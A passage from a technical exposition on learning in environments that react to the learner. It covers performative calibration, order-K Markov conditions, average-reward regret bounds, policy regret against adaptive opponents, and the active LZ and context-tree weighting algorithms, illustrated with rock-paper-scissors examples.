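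This test is far too easy to pass. Perdomo and Recht show that the method amounts to repeating the last outcome. Against the drivers with a cutoff, it forecasts 0 before every jam and 1 before every clear day. Every forecast is as wrong as possible, but the average forecast still matches the share of days with jams.

A better test keeps a record for each part of the scale. For each possible forecast p, let

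S(p) = the sum over past days i of K(p, pᵢ)(yᵢ − pᵢ)

where the weight K is 1 if the past forecast pᵢ equals p and falls smoothly towards 0 as they move apart. If S(p) is positive, past forecasts near p have been too low. The forecaster chooses the next forecast as follows:

1. If S(1) is zero or positive, announce 1.
2. Otherwise, if S(0) is zero or negative, announce 0.
3. Otherwise, S is positive at 0 and negative at 1, so it is zero somewhere in between. Find such a point by repeatedly halving the interval, and announce it.

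Suppose the forecaster has announced 0.4 on five days, four of which had a jam, and 0.6 on five days, two of which had one. At 0.4 there were 4 − 2 = 2 more jams than forecast, and at 0.6 there was 3 − 2 = 1 fewer. With K(p, q) = exp(−50(p − q)²),

S(p) = 2 exp(−50(p − 0.4)²) − exp(−50(p − 0.6)²)

which is zero at p ≈ 0.535, so this is the next forecast. The overall record now follows the same equation as E², with S(p) in place of E in the middle term. That term is zero whether or not there is a jam, so the drivers gain nothing by hearing the forecast first.

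A suitable p exists by the same continuity argument as in 1954, applied to S, which the forecaster constructs, instead of f. The reaction may therefore jump, change from day to day, or depend on the entire past, so no stationarity or Markov assumption is needed. With a suitable K, Perdomo and Recht bound the total error by 2√T for every test whose weights on the forecasts change gradually, which is an average of at most 0.02 per day after 10,000 days. Vovk and colleagues show that against a source with a cutoff at 0.5, the forecasts converge to 0.5, and no observer who reads them with finite precision can detect the miscalibration.

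Vovk and colleagues also tried the method on sources that do not react to the forecasts. On 1,000 simulated tosses of a fair coin, its forecasts were almost indistinguishable from those of Laplace's rule. When 1,000 zeros followed, the method's forecasts fell fairly quickly.

Perdomo uses this day-by-day guarantee to build a single randomised predictor for many people with different features, such as age and medical history. The predictor picks one of its past forecasting rules at random, and its calibration error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of observations n grows. For this result, the features must come from a fixed distribution and the way people respond to forecasts must not change over time, but that response may be discontinuous.

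### What calibration does not secure

Calibration is a much weaker guarantee than convergence to the true conditional probabilities, which a mixture achieves when it includes the true source. On the sequence 010101…, a constant forecast of 1/2 is perfectly calibrated, even though the previous symbol determines the next one. Perdomo and Recht accordingly say that calibration has little value beyond letting people read forecasts as probabilities.

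When forecasts affect events, a calibrated forecast can also lead to a worse result than a slightly inaccurate one. Perdomo proves that forecasts calibrated against a suitable set of tests are stable under squared loss. If the outcomes look as if they were drawn from the forecast probabilities, no alternative forecast can do better on those outcomes. But a stable forecast can have nearly the highest possible performative risk, which is the expected loss of a forecast on the outcomes that follow its own publication.

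In Perdomo's example, the probability of the event is p + 0.01 if the forecast p is at most 0.5, and p − 0.01 if it is higher. A forecast of 0 has an expected squared loss of only 0.01, but it is one percentage point too low, because the event then happens 1% of the time. A forecaster who refits to correct this error will announce 0.01, then 0.02, and so on, and will still be one point too low each time. After 50 rounds the forecast reaches 0.5 and the loss is about 0.25, so refitting has made an almost certain outcome about as hard to predict as a coin toss. A forecaster who chooses at random, with equal probability, between 0.5 and a number just above it passes every test that changes gradually with the forecast, but its loss stays at about 0.25.

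Two forecasts can have the same performative risk even when their outcomes differ in ways that matter. For the bank, the forecasts 0.02 and 0.98 are both correct, and both have an expected squared loss of 0.0196, but the bank almost always survives after one and almost always fails after the other. A forecaster who cares which happens has to include it in the loss, and Perdomo mentions losses that reward particular outcomes as well as accuracy. Farina and Perdomo consider it an important open question which kinds of response would make stable forecasts optimal too.

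Finding a better forecast also requires knowing how people would react to it. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) identify a trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it. In their worst case, the people in the sample make the predictions come true while the wider population does the opposite, for instance when an app's existing users react differently from its potential users. The predictions then look much more accurate in the forecaster's records than they are for the wider population. Even when the sample and the population react alike, records of days with one forecast may not show what would have happened with another. The bank could publish a 98% chance of its own failure to see how people react, but doing so would probably make it fail.

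## What does the Markov assumption supply in place of stationarity?

The Markov assumption limits what the state can contain. Without such a limit, a time-invariant kernel doesn't help a learner. In the version of the assumption closest to sequence prediction, the state consists of the last few steps.

### The order-K condition

An environment meets the order-K condition if

P(next observation | whole history, new action) = P(next observation | last K observations, last K actions)

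where the new action counts as one of the last K. The probabilities on the right are the same at every date. The condition restricts the environment but not the learner, which can choose its actions by any rule, including one that uses the whole history.

Farias, Moallemi and colleagues (2007), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the condition with rock-paper-scissors. The observation is the opponent's move, and the condition holds if the opponent's choice, which may be random, depends only on the last K − 1 games. (The opponent cannot see the learner's new move before choosing.)

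Suppose a win scores 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0, and the opponent reacts only to the learner's previous move, with these probabilities:

| Learner's previous move | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Rock or scissors | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

This opponent meets the condition with K = 2.

### Counting within a context

A context is the contents of the window. Finite alphabets allow only finitely many contexts, so at least one must keep recurring. By contrast, the stationary process on which every predictor fails keeps producing situations that have never occurred before.

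If the learner plays its three moves equally often, the opponent plays scissors in 40% of games. If the learner settles on rock, that share rises to 60%, and if it settles on paper, the share falls to zero. But the probability of scissors right after the learner plays rock is always 0.6. Each time a context recurs, the next observation is a fresh draw from the same distribution, regardless of what led to that context, so the observed frequency within the context converges to the true probability. After 100 visits, the standard error is about 0.05. Keeping separate counts for each context therefore handles effects that last up to K steps, just as keeping separate counts for each action is enough when only the latest action matters.

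### Planning with the Bellman equation

A learner that knows these probabilities can work out how to act by solving one equation per context. Let s be the current context, r(s, a) the expected reward for action a there, and P(s′ | s, a) the probability that the next context is s′. Let ρ* be the highest possible long-run average reward. The Bellman equation, in the average-reward form that appears in *Finite Constant Frontiers and Auditable Regret Certificates for Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is

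ρ* + h*(s) = the maximum over a of [ r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) h*(s′) ]

where the sum runs over all next contexts s′. The number h*(s), called the bias, measures how good a starting point s is. A learner that starts in a context with a bias of 2 and acts optimally will collect two more units of reward in the long run than one that starts in a context with a bias of 0.

In the game above, only two contexts matter, "after paper" and "after another move". A learner that always plays paper wins every game after the first, so ρ* = 1. We can set the bias after paper to 0. After another move, paper scores 0.3 on average in the first game and 1 in every later game, so the bias there is 0.3 − 1 = −0.7. The left side of the equation for this context is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. On the right side, rock gives 0.7 − 0.7 = 0, scissors gives 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2, and paper gives 0.3 + 0 = 0.3. Paper is therefore the best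 move, even though rock would score more in the next game. A learner that looked only one game ahead would play rock forever and average 0.7.

Without the order-K condition, the equation would need a separate bias for every possible history, and no history occurs twice in a single run.

Farias and colleagues discount a reward n steps ahead by the factor αⁿ, for some α below 1. If α is close enough to 1, the resulting policy also achieves the best long-run average reward.

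### Long-run averages

Under a fixed-window policy, the current context determines the probabilities of the next one, so the sequence of contexts is a Markov chain with finitely many states. The expected average reward therefore converges from any starting point. Only finitely many fixed-window policies choose a definite action in each context, and Farias and colleagues note that the best of these does as well in the long run as any policy that uses the whole history.

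Without the order-K condition, these limits may not exist. For example, an environment that depends on the time step could give rewards of 1 and 0 in alternating phases, each twice as long as the one before, and no policy would have a long-run average reward. The condition thus gives the learner a well-defined target.

### Early mistakes can still be permanent

An early action can have permanent effects even when the window is finite. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose the opponent cooperates if both players cooperated in the previous round, and otherwise defects. This opponent looks back only one round, but a single defection by the learner ends cooperation forever, because the opponent defects in the next round and its own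 defection then makes it defect again in every later round. Wrecking a delivery robot is similarly permanent if the robot then observes "destroyed" at every step.

Farias and colleagues therefore also assume that the best long-run average is the same from every starting context. This is true, for instance, if every observation has a positive probability in every context. They warn that if the assumption is false, very early actions may be critical.

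Most of the theory for Markov decision processes uses a quantitative version of this assumption, the diameter:

D = the maximum over pairs of states s and s′ of the expected number of steps from s to s′ under the policy that gets there fastest

An environment is called communicating if its diameter D is finite. A weakly communicating environment may also have states that the learner eventually leaves for good, whatever it does. If the only way into some state is an action that works one time in a hundred, D is at least 100. D is infinite for the unforgiving opponent and the destructible robot, and it is 1 for the rock-paper-scissors game with its two relevant contexts.

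### Exploration and regret

The learner must also explore. If it always plays rock, it collects no data on what the opponent does after paper. Theorists usually measure the cost of learning by the regret after T steps:

regret = Tρ* − total reward

The standard algorithm is UCRL2, which Jaksch, Ortner and Auer published in full in 2010. It explores by being optimistic:

1. For each state and action, it estimates the expected reward and the transition probabilities, with a margin of error that shrinks as the data accumulate.
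2. Among all environments within these margins, it finds the one that allows the highest average reward, and the policy that achieves it.
3. It follows this policy until the number of times it has used some action in some state has doubled, and then returns to the first step.

An action with little data has wide margins, so it looks promising. If the learner tries it, either the reward is high or the new data correct the overestimate.

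With S states and A actions, the regret of UCRL2 is at most of order DS√(AT), ignoring logarithmic factors. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer also proved that no algorithm can guarantee regret below order √(DSAT). According to *Reinforcement Learning in a Birth and Death Process* (2023), this lower bound applies if S and A are at least 10, D is at least 20 log_A S, and T is at least DSA.

With 100 states, 10 actions and a diameter of 40, the two bounds differ by a factor of √(DS) ≈ 63, and the constants weaken the guarantee further. Maillard, Munos and Ryabko (2013), in *Selecting the State-Representation in Reinforcement Learning*, use UCRL2's bound in the form 34DS√(AT log(T/δ)), where δ is the probability that it fails. In the same example with δ = 0.05, this bound exceeds T for about the first six trillion steps, so it guarantees nothing over that period.

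Later work replaced D with the span of h*, the difference between its largest and smallest values. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the span is never larger than D and can be far smaller. In the game above it is 0.7. The optimal order of regret is then √(span × SAT). Boone and Zhang (2024), in *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs*, gave the first efficient algorithm that achieves this order without knowing the span in advance.

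However, their guarantee matches the optimal order only when T is at least span¹⁰S⁴⁰A²⁰, as Zamir, Zurek and Chen (2026) point out in *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs*. With ten states, two actions and a span of 1, that is more than 10⁴⁶ steps. Zamir and colleagues reduce the regret added to the optimal term to order span²S³A. In the same example, the optimal term is then the larger one after about 200,000 steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. They also prove that no algorithm can reduce the additional term below order span²SA without knowing the span in advance. In a deterministic environment, the regret of a version that knows the span hardly grows with T.

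Zamir and colleagues also study a regret measure that compares each reward with the best discounted future from the state the learner has actually reached. This measure requires no assumption about reachability, but under it a robot that has destroyed itself incurs no further regret.

### The cost of a long window

When the learner chooses an action, its context consists of the last K observations and the K − 1 actions between them. With three possible observations and three actions, there are 3ᴷ × 3ᴷ⁻¹ = 3²ᴷ⁻¹ contexts.

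| K | Contexts | Context–action pairs | Games needed for 100 uses of each pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 9 | 900 |
| 2 | 27 | 81 | 8,100 |
| 4 | 2,187 | 6,561 | 656,100 |
| 8 | 14,348,907 | 43,046,721 | about 4.3 billion |

The last column assumes that the learner can spread its games evenly over the pairs, which it usually cannot. Even with that assumption, the last row would take 136 years at one game per second. Doubling K from 4 to 8 multiplies the number of contexts by 6,561 and multiplies a regret bound proportional to √S by 81. A forecaster in a passive environment would need only the observations, so for K = 4 it would have 81 contexts instead of 2,187.

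Much of this effort may be wasted. The opponent above reacts to a single move, but a learner that sets K to 8 has to learn this reaction separately in millions of contexts.

### When the window is too short

If K is too small, each context combines situations with different probabilities, in proportions that depend on the learner's policy. The counts then drift when the policy changes, as they do for a learner that ignores its actions.

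Suppose the learner assumes that K = 1, so its context contains the opponent's last move but not its own. While it chooses among its three moves with equal probability, rock scores 0.63 on average, paper 0.53 and scissors 0.33. The learner therefore switches to rock, and its average rises to 0.7. Its forecasts of the opponent's moves soon become accurate, and rock is the best reply given those forecasts. Always playing paper would score 1, but nothing the learner observes indicates this.

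Occasional exploration doesn't correct this mistake. If the learner plays rock but tries paper at random in 1% of games, nearly every attempt follows a game of rock, so paper scores 0.3 × 0.99 + 1 × 0.01 = 0.307 on average. The benefit of paper comes in the next game, but the learner's context has no record of what caused it. More data of this kind would only make the learner more certain that rock is better.

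### Choosing among candidate descriptions

A learner that doesn't know K can consider several values at once. Maillard, Munos and Ryabko study a more general problem, in which the learner has a finite list of state descriptions, each a rule that turns any history into one of finitely many states. The descriptions could be windows of different lengths, features extracted from video, or different ways of rounding a continuous measurement. At least one description must turn the environment into a weakly communicating Markov decision process, but the learner doesn't know which.

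The obvious approach would be to test each description statistically and discard those that are not Markov. But Maillard and colleagues make no assumptions about how the wrong descriptions behave, and a classical test needs a definite alternative hypothesis. Their algorithm, called Best Lower Bound, therefore judges the descriptions by reward. It works in stages, each twice as long as the one before:

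1. For a stage of length τ, it spends τ^(2/3) steps on exploration, divided equally among the descriptions. It runs UCRL2 on each as if that description were correct.
2. It subtracts a margin of error from each average reward. The margin is proportional to the number of states, so long windows start at a disadvantage.
3. It continues with the description that has the highest result, and drops it for the rest of the stage if the rewards fall below that level.

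With eight descriptions and a stage of about a million steps, exploration takes about 10,300 steps, or 1,290 per description. The algorithm never identifies the correct description. It may keep using a wrong one, but only while the rewards are at least as good as those it predicts from the correct one.

The regret is of order T^(2/3), compared with the best policy for the best correct description. Because the algorithm has to guess the diameter D, the bound also includes a constant that can be as large as 2ᴰ, which is about a trillion for D = 40. *Optimal Regret Bounds for Selecting the State Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (Maillard, Nguyen and colleagues, 2013) removed this constant and reduced the regret to order √T. Its algorithm is optimistic about descriptions as well as actions, rather than exploring all descriptions equally. It chooses the description with the highest optimistic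 estimate of reward, after a penalty for complexity, and drops it if the actual rewards fall short. The regret then grows with T no faster than if the learner had known a correct description from the start.

Both results require the list to contain a correct description. *Selecting Near-Optimal Approximate State Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) requires only an approximately Markov description, which matters because a hidden state can make every finite window inexact. *Model Selection for Average Reward RL with Application to Utility Maximization* (2024) applies model selection to repeated games, again with bounds that depend on the span. Farias and colleagues use Lempel–Ziv parsing to lengthen the contexts as data accumulate, so they don't need a list of window lengths.

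### Policy regret

There is a parallel theory that makes no assumptions about probabilities. An opponent sets a loss between 0 and 1 for each round, which can depend on the date and on all the learner's actions so far. The learner sees only the loss of the action it took. Write fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) for the loss in round t after the actions x₁, …, xₜ. The usual definition of regret compares this loss with fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, y), where y is some fixed action. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, object that this describes an impossible situation, in which the opponent reacts to the learner's actual moves while the learner secretly plays y. They propose a different measure:

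policy regret = expected sum of fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) − the minimum over y of the sum of fₜ(y, …, y)

The learner's loss is now compared with what it would have lost by playing y from the beginning, including the opponent's reactions to y.

*Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) shows that the difference matters in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In its version of the game, each player gets 0.6 per round if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. Two players who follow tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, each get 0.6 in every round. Yet their usual regret grows in proportion to T, because it is calculated as if the other player would have kept cooperating with a player who defected. If both players keep the usual regret small, they end up defecting and get 0.2 per round.

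Arora and colleagues prove that no learner can keep its policy regret small against every opponent with unlimited memory. For any learner, let y be an action it chooses in the first round with probability p > 0. The opponent sets all losses to 0 in that round. From then on, every action has a loss of 1 if the learner's first action was y, and 0 otherwise. The learner's expected loss is therefore p in every later round, but playing any action other than y in every round would have lost nothing. If p is 1/2, the policy regret after 1,000 rounds is about 500. The usual regret is zero, because all actions have the same loss within each round.

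This opponent is the environment in which only the first action matters, tailored to a particular learner. The learner has no data when it makes its first choice, so it cannot avoid the mistake. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) applies the same argument to Markov games, using an opponent that reacts only to the policy the learner used in the first episode.

### Opponents with bounded memory

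Suppose instead that each loss depends only on the current action and the m actions before it. Arora and colleagues show that a learner can then adapt any standard bandit algorithm. It repeats each action for a batch of τ rounds and gives the algorithm only the average loss, as if the batch were a single round. If τ is larger than m, the policy regret is at most

τ R(T/τ) + mT/τ + τ

where R(J) is the algorithm's usual regret over J rounds. The middle term covers the first m rounds of each batch, when the opponent may still be reacting to the previous action. The last term covers an incomplete batch at the end. For standard algorithms R(J) grows like √J, so the first term grows like √(Tτ). Setting τ proportional to T^(1/3) balances it against the middle term and gives a total of order T^(2/3). With three actions, m = 1, a million rounds and batches of 35, the bound is about 57,000, or 0.057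 per round.

Exploring in batches also corrects the mistake that isolated exploration could not. In rock-paper-scissors, playing paper for 35 consecutive games scores an average of 0.3 in the first game and 1 in each of the others. The batch averages 0.98, far above the 0.7 for rock.

The order T^(2/3) is close to the best possible. *Bandits with Switching Costs* (Dekel, Ding and colleagues, 2013) proves this for the case where the learner incurs a loss of 1 each time it changes its action, so m = 1. In the construction, the losses of all actions rise and fall together at random, and one action is always better by a margin of about T^(−1/3). This shared drift means that comparing one action's loss now with another's many rounds ago reveals little. The learner gains information mainly by switching, as *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (2013) also explains.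 It needs about T^(2/3) switches to detect the margin, and these add about T^(2/3) to its loss. If it switches less, it can't detect the margin and loses about T^(−1/3) per round, which also adds up to about T^(2/3) over T rounds.

The lower bound of Dekel and colleagues left a logarithmic gap. *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs* (Gan, 2026) closed it by proving that, for a fixed number of actions, the optimal regret has exact order (T/log T)^(2/3). Simple batching is therefore slightly suboptimal. Gan's algorithm improves on it by switching at random times and giving more weight to the losses just before and after each switch.

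In a Markov decision process, regret of order √T is possible because the transition kernel never changes, so old data on one action remain comparable with new data on another. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) uses a similar restriction on opponents to achieve policy regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. It assumes that the opponent follows a fixed rule whose response changes smoothly with the learner's recent policies.

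The bound for batches grows only in proportion to m + 1, whereas the number of contexts grows exponentially with K. The slower growth is possible because the benchmark is much weaker. Suppose an opponent plays the move that beats the learner's previous move with probability 0.8, and each of the others with probability 0.1. Any constant action then averages 0.15, but a learner that always plays the best reply to the opponent's most likely move averages 0.85. Policy regret measured against constant actions does not count the missed gain. However, *Complete Policy Regret Bounds for Tallying Bandits* (2022) notes that competing with every possible sequence of actions can be infeasible even if the opponent's memory is bounded.

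Liu and colleagues compare the learner with strategies that also react to the history, and prove that its regret can be small only if both the opponent and the comparison strategy have imperfect memory. Limiting each player's memory to the last m rounds may not be enough, even for m = 1, because players can carry information forward in their own moves, as the unforgiving opponent does. Liu and colleagues instead require the influence of earlier rounds to fade exponentially. Under this condition, an opponent that ever cooperates must have some chance of cooperating after any history, so a single defection cannot end cooperation permanently.

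An earlier paper, *Combining expert advice in reactive environments* (De Farias and Megiddo, 2006), develops methods that treat whole strategies as experts and try to do as well as the best of them when the environment responds to the learner. According to Arora and colleagues, the paper's analysis assumes that the learner can, at any point in the game, find out the value of any constant action by repeating it for long enough. This assumption rules out permanent damage from earlier actions. Arora and colleagues also observe that bounded memory serves broadly the same purpose as Ryabko and Hutter's condition for environments with unlimited memory, which requires that the learner can recover quickly from its mistakes.

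## Can a data-compression method learn to act when the memory length is unknown?

The active LZ algorithm of Farias and colleagues (posted in 2007, published in 2010) uses Lempel–Ziv parsing to learn how to act. Their theorem covers environments that meet the order-K condition for some finite K, which the learner does not need to know. They note that if the learner did know K, an earlier algorithm by Kearns and Singh would be enough.

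Farias and colleagues work with costs instead of rewards, so lower numbers are better and a reward of 1 becomes a cost of −1.

### Phrases made of observations and actions

Active LZ cuts the combined record of observations and actions into phrases, and the context is again the current phrase so far. At each step the algorithm does the following:

1. It receives an observation and adds it to the current phrase.
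2. If this context has occurred before, the algorithm explores with probability γₜ by picking an action at random. Otherwise it takes the action with the lowest estimated cost.
3. If the context is new, the algorithm picks an action at random, adds the context to a tree, and works backwards through the phrase to update its estimates. The next observation starts a new phrase.

For each context the tree stores a count and a cost-to-go, which is an estimate of all future costs, discounted by a factor α per step. The counts give the estimated probability of the next observation x after action a:

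P̂(x | context, a) = (N(context, a, x) + 1/2) / (N(context, a) + m/2)

Here N(context, a, x) is the number of past phrases in which a and then x followed the context, N(context, a) is the sum of these numbers over all x, and m is the number of possible observations. This is the Krichevsky–Trofimov rule, with separate counts for each context and action. The cost-to-go follows from a discounted form of the Bellman equation:

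Ĵ(context) = the minimum over a of Σ P̂(x | context, a) [ cost + α Ĵ(context, a, x) ]

where the sum runs over all observations x. Contexts that have not yet occurred have a cost-to-go of zero. The algorithm applies the equation once to each context in the finished phrase, starting from the end, so news about a late step reaches the earlier ones in a single pass.

### The first four phrases by hand

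Take the environment in which one action produces a 1 with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.2. Call the better action b and the other a. Let each 1 cost −1 and each 0 cost nothing, and let α be 0.8. A run might begin like this:

| Step | Observation | Context | New? | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | yes | b (random) |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | yes | a (random) |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | no | b (tie) |
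| 4 | 1 | 0b1 | yes | a (random) |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | no | b (lowest cost) |
| 6 | 1 | 0b1 | no | b (tie) |
| 7 | 1 | 0b1b1 | yes | a (random) |

The phrases are 0, 1, 0b1 and 0b1b1. At step 1 the algorithm has no data, so it assigns probability 1/2 to a 1 after either action and records a cost-to-go of −0.5 for context 0. It does the same for context 1 at step 2.

At step 3 the two actions tie, and the algorithm happens to choose b. A 1 follows, completing the phrase 0b1, and this new context gets a cost-to-go of −0.5. The algorithm then moves back to context 0, where it now estimates the probability of a 1 after b as (1 + 1/2)/(1 + 1) = 0.75. The estimated cost of b in this context is 0.75 × (−1 + 0.8 × (−0.5)) = −1.05, while that of a stays at −0.5, so the algorithm favors b at step 5.

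After step 7, context 0b1 has a cost-to-go of −1.05. In context 0, the estimated probability of a 1 after b is 2.5/3 ≈ 0.83, and the cost-to-go is 0.83 × (−1 + 0.8 × (−1.05)) ≈ −1.53. The correct value for a learner that always takes b is −0.9/(1 − 0.8) = −4.5. The estimate is still far off, mainly because the tree is only three observations deep and leaves out all later costs.

The algorithm also wastes some data in this example. The 1 at step 2 resulted from action b at step 1, but it began a new phrase, so no count links the two. Although only the latest action matters in this environment, the algorithm has to learn the effect of b separately in contexts 0, 0b1 and 0b1b1.

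In return, the method needs little bookkeeping. Each phrase adds one context to the tree, and Farias and colleagues note that computation and storage per step stay bounded.

### The theorem and its assumptions

The theorem assumes that:

- the sets of observations and actions are finite, and the costs are bounded;
- the environment meets the order-K condition for some finite K;
- the lowest achievable long-run average cost, λ*, is the same from every starting window;
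- α is close enough to 1 that the best policy for discounted costs is also best for the long-run average;
- the exploration probability γₜ never rises, tends to zero, and is always at least (a₁/log t)^(1/(a₂K̄)) for some constants a₁ > 0 and a₂ > 1.

Under these assumptions, with probability 1,

(total cost of the first T steps) / T → λ* as T → ∞

The number K̄ in the last assumption is how many steps ahead the tree must be accurate for the algorithm to plan correctly. It is different from K and depends on α and the environment. A learner that doesn't know K̄ could let γₜ fall like 1/log log t, which is eventually slow enough for any K̄.

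If the third assumption fails, the analysis still applies to the group of windows in which the learner ends up.

The right α also depends on the unknown environment. Farias and colleagues suggest restarting the algorithm in epochs, each twice as long as the last, with α = 1 − βₖ in epoch k. They sketch a proof that this works if βₖ tends to zero no faster than 1/log log k. With βₖ = 1/log log k, α would be only about 0.18 after a billion steps. Multiplying βₖ by a constant below 1 would start α closer to 1, but α would approach 1 just as slowly.

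One example is an encoder that sends data over a noisy channel to a decoder it cannot change. If the source depends on its last N symbols, the channel on its last M inputs and the decoder on the last L channel outputs, the order-K condition holds with K equal to the larger of N and L + M − 1. The encoder can then learn to limit the distortion without knowing N.

### Why the average cost converges

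The proof first uses a compression bound: in a context with n visits, the total log loss of the add-1/2 estimate exceeds that of the best fixed forecast by at most (m/2) log n plus a constant. In T steps there are at most CT/log T phrases, for some constant C, so the tree has few contexts compared with the amount of data. Summed over all contexts, the excess loss is of order T log log T/log T. The excess per step therefore tends to zero, and Pinsker's inequality then implies that the forecasts for the chosen actions are off by more than any fixed margin ε̄ at a vanishing fraction of steps.

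This step depends on K being finite, because only contexts at least K steps long are guaranteed to have one fixed distribution for each action. Shorter contexts occur fewer than K times per phrase, and there are too few phrases for these contexts to matter in the long run.

Accurate forecasts for the chosen actions are not enough for planning, as the example of the learner that never tried option B shows. Exploration extends the accuracy to nearby contexts. Suppose the tree is wrong about some context that the learner could reach within K̄ steps, and let p be the smallest non-zero probability in the kernel. The learner will reach that context, take the relevant action and so make a one-step error with probability at least about (pγₜ)^(K̄+1). One-step errors are rare, so if γₜ falls slowly enough, the learner can only rarely be near a context about which the tree is wrong. This argument also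 needs K to be finite, because the kernel then has finitely many probabilities and p must be above zero.

Next comes the link from forecasts to actions. Suppose the current context is at least K steps long, every continuation of up to K̄ steps has occurred before, and all the probability estimates there are within ε̄ of the truth. If costs lie between −g and g, the error in the cost-to-go is at most

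2gε̄/(1 − α)² + gαᴷ̄/(1 − α)

The first term comes from wrong probabilities and the second from everything beyond the depth K̄. With finitely many windows, there is a smallest gap between the best action and the next best. Once the error is well below that gap, the action with the lowest estimated cost is exactly optimal. Without a finite K, the gaps could be arbitrarily small, and then no single ε̄ would be small enough for every window.

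The last step is to show that optimal actions lead to a low average cost. The learner acts suboptimally only when it explores or when the tree is inaccurate nearby, and the fraction of steps where either happens goes to zero. Farias and colleagues divide time into long blocks of equal length. In nearly all blocks every action is optimal, so the cost matches that of an optimal policy started from the same window. Because there are finitely many windows, a single block length can bring the average close to λ* from all of them.

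### How slow the convergence is

The fraction of suboptimal actions after T steps falls like (1/log T)ᶜ for some constant c below 1. If c were 1/2, halving the fraction would require raising T to the fourth power, for example from a million steps to 10²⁴. Farias and colleagues attribute the slow rate to the probability estimates and note that many Lempel–Ziv schemes for prediction and compression share it.

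The constants in the proof make the problem worse. With α = 0.9 and g = 1, keeping both terms of the cost-to-go error at or below 0.05 requires ε̄ = 0.00025 and K̄ = 51. If a₁ = 1 and a₂ = 2, the learner must then act at random 97% of the time after a million steps, and still 95% of the time after 10¹⁰⁰, to meet the exploration condition. A smaller a₁ lowers these figures only slightly. In a game like rock-paper-scissors, with nine combinations of action and observation at each step, the proof also requires accurate estimates for the 9⁵¹ (about 10⁴⁸) possible 51-step continuations of a context. These are requirements of the proof, and a faster schedule may well work in practice.

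### The rock-paper-scissors experiment

Farias and colleagues tested the algorithm at rock-paper-scissors. The opponent plays rock again if its rock beat the learner's scissors in the previous round, and otherwise picks its move at random. The learner receives a penalty of −1 for a win, 0 for a draw and 1 for a loss.

The best strategy is to play scissors until the opponent beats it with rock, then play paper once, and repeat. Against random moves, scissors has an expected cost of zero, and the opponent takes three games on average to play rock. Paper is then certain to win the next game. Each cycle therefore lasts four games on average and has an expected cost of −1, or −0.25 per game.

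The player used for comparison with active LZ uses Lempel–Ziv parsing only to predict the opponent's next move, then plays the move that beats it. This predictive player improved a little and then stalled well short of the optimum. It can learn to play paper after losing to rock, but has no reason to set up that situation. When the opponent moves at random, all three moves have the same expected score in the next game, so only a player that looks further ahead prefers scissors.

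A short calculation, not part of the published experiment, shows roughly how large the loss is. Suppose a one-step player knows the opponent's rule exactly and breaks ties at random. When the opponent moves at random, the player plays scissors against rock with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. On average it therefore plays nine games at an expected cost of zero before each certain win, which comes to −1 in ten games, or −0.1 a game. Even with perfect prediction, this player would get less than half of what is available.

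Active LZ kept improving throughout the experiment, but according to the paper, the time needed to reach the optimum appears to be substantial. The paper also describes a way to make the tree exponentially smaller by leaving earlier actions out of the contexts. This works if the environment responds only to past observations and the latest action. The opponent in this experiment does not meet this condition, because it reacts to the learner's previous move.

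### Context-tree weighting

Farias and colleagues expected that replacing the Lempel–Ziv tree with context-tree weighting, a compression method that Willems, Shtarkov and Tjalkens published in 1995, would improve the convergence rate. Context-tree weighting reads the context backwards from the present, so it doesn't restart with an empty context at each new phrase, as Lempel–Ziv does. Each new bit updates the counts for contexts of every length up to a limit D.

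The method averages over trees that use a long window after some histories and a short one after others. There are 26 such trees for binary data with D = 3 and 458,330 with D = 5. A mixture that handled them one by one would soon become impractical, but the trees share most of their parts. Let KT(s) be the probability that the add-1/2 rule gives to all the bits that have followed context s. For contexts shorter than D, the weighted probability is

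P(s) = ½ KT(s) + ½ P(0s) P(1s)

where 0s and 1s are the context s extended one bit further into the past. For contexts of length D, P(s) is just KT(s). The first term treats s as long enough, and the second splits it. The value for the empty context is the probability that the whole mixture gives to the data. According to *Bayesian Context Trees* (2020), this calculation is exact and takes time proportional to the length of the data, although the number of trees grows doubly exponentially with D.

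Suppose D = 1 and the string is 01010, with the first bit used only as context. The tree that ignores context assigns the remaining two 1s and two 0s a probability of 3/128 ≈ 0.023. The tree that uses context assigns them 3/8 × 3/8 ≈ 0.141, because 1 follows 0 twice and 0 follows 1 twice. Both trees started with weight 1/2, so after four predictions the tree that uses context has about 86% of the weight. When D is larger, larger trees generally start with less weight, so they dominate only after the data support them.

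*Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010) adapted the method to a learner that acts by making a small change. The learner adds the bits of each action to the history but does not update any counts for them, so the trees can use actions to predict observations without predicting the actions. The result is a mixture over environments. The policy cancels in this kind of mixture, so the learner avoids self-delusion.

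### MC-AIXI-CTW

*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) turned this predictor into a learner that acts, usually called MC-AIXI-CTW. It approximates AIXI, Hutter's ideal learner, which plans with a mixture over all computable environments and is incomputable. MC-AIXI-CTW replaces that mixture with context-tree weighting, using one tree for each bit of the observation and reward. To plan, it samples hundreds or thousands of possible futures from its model, tries promising actions more often, and compares the average rewards.

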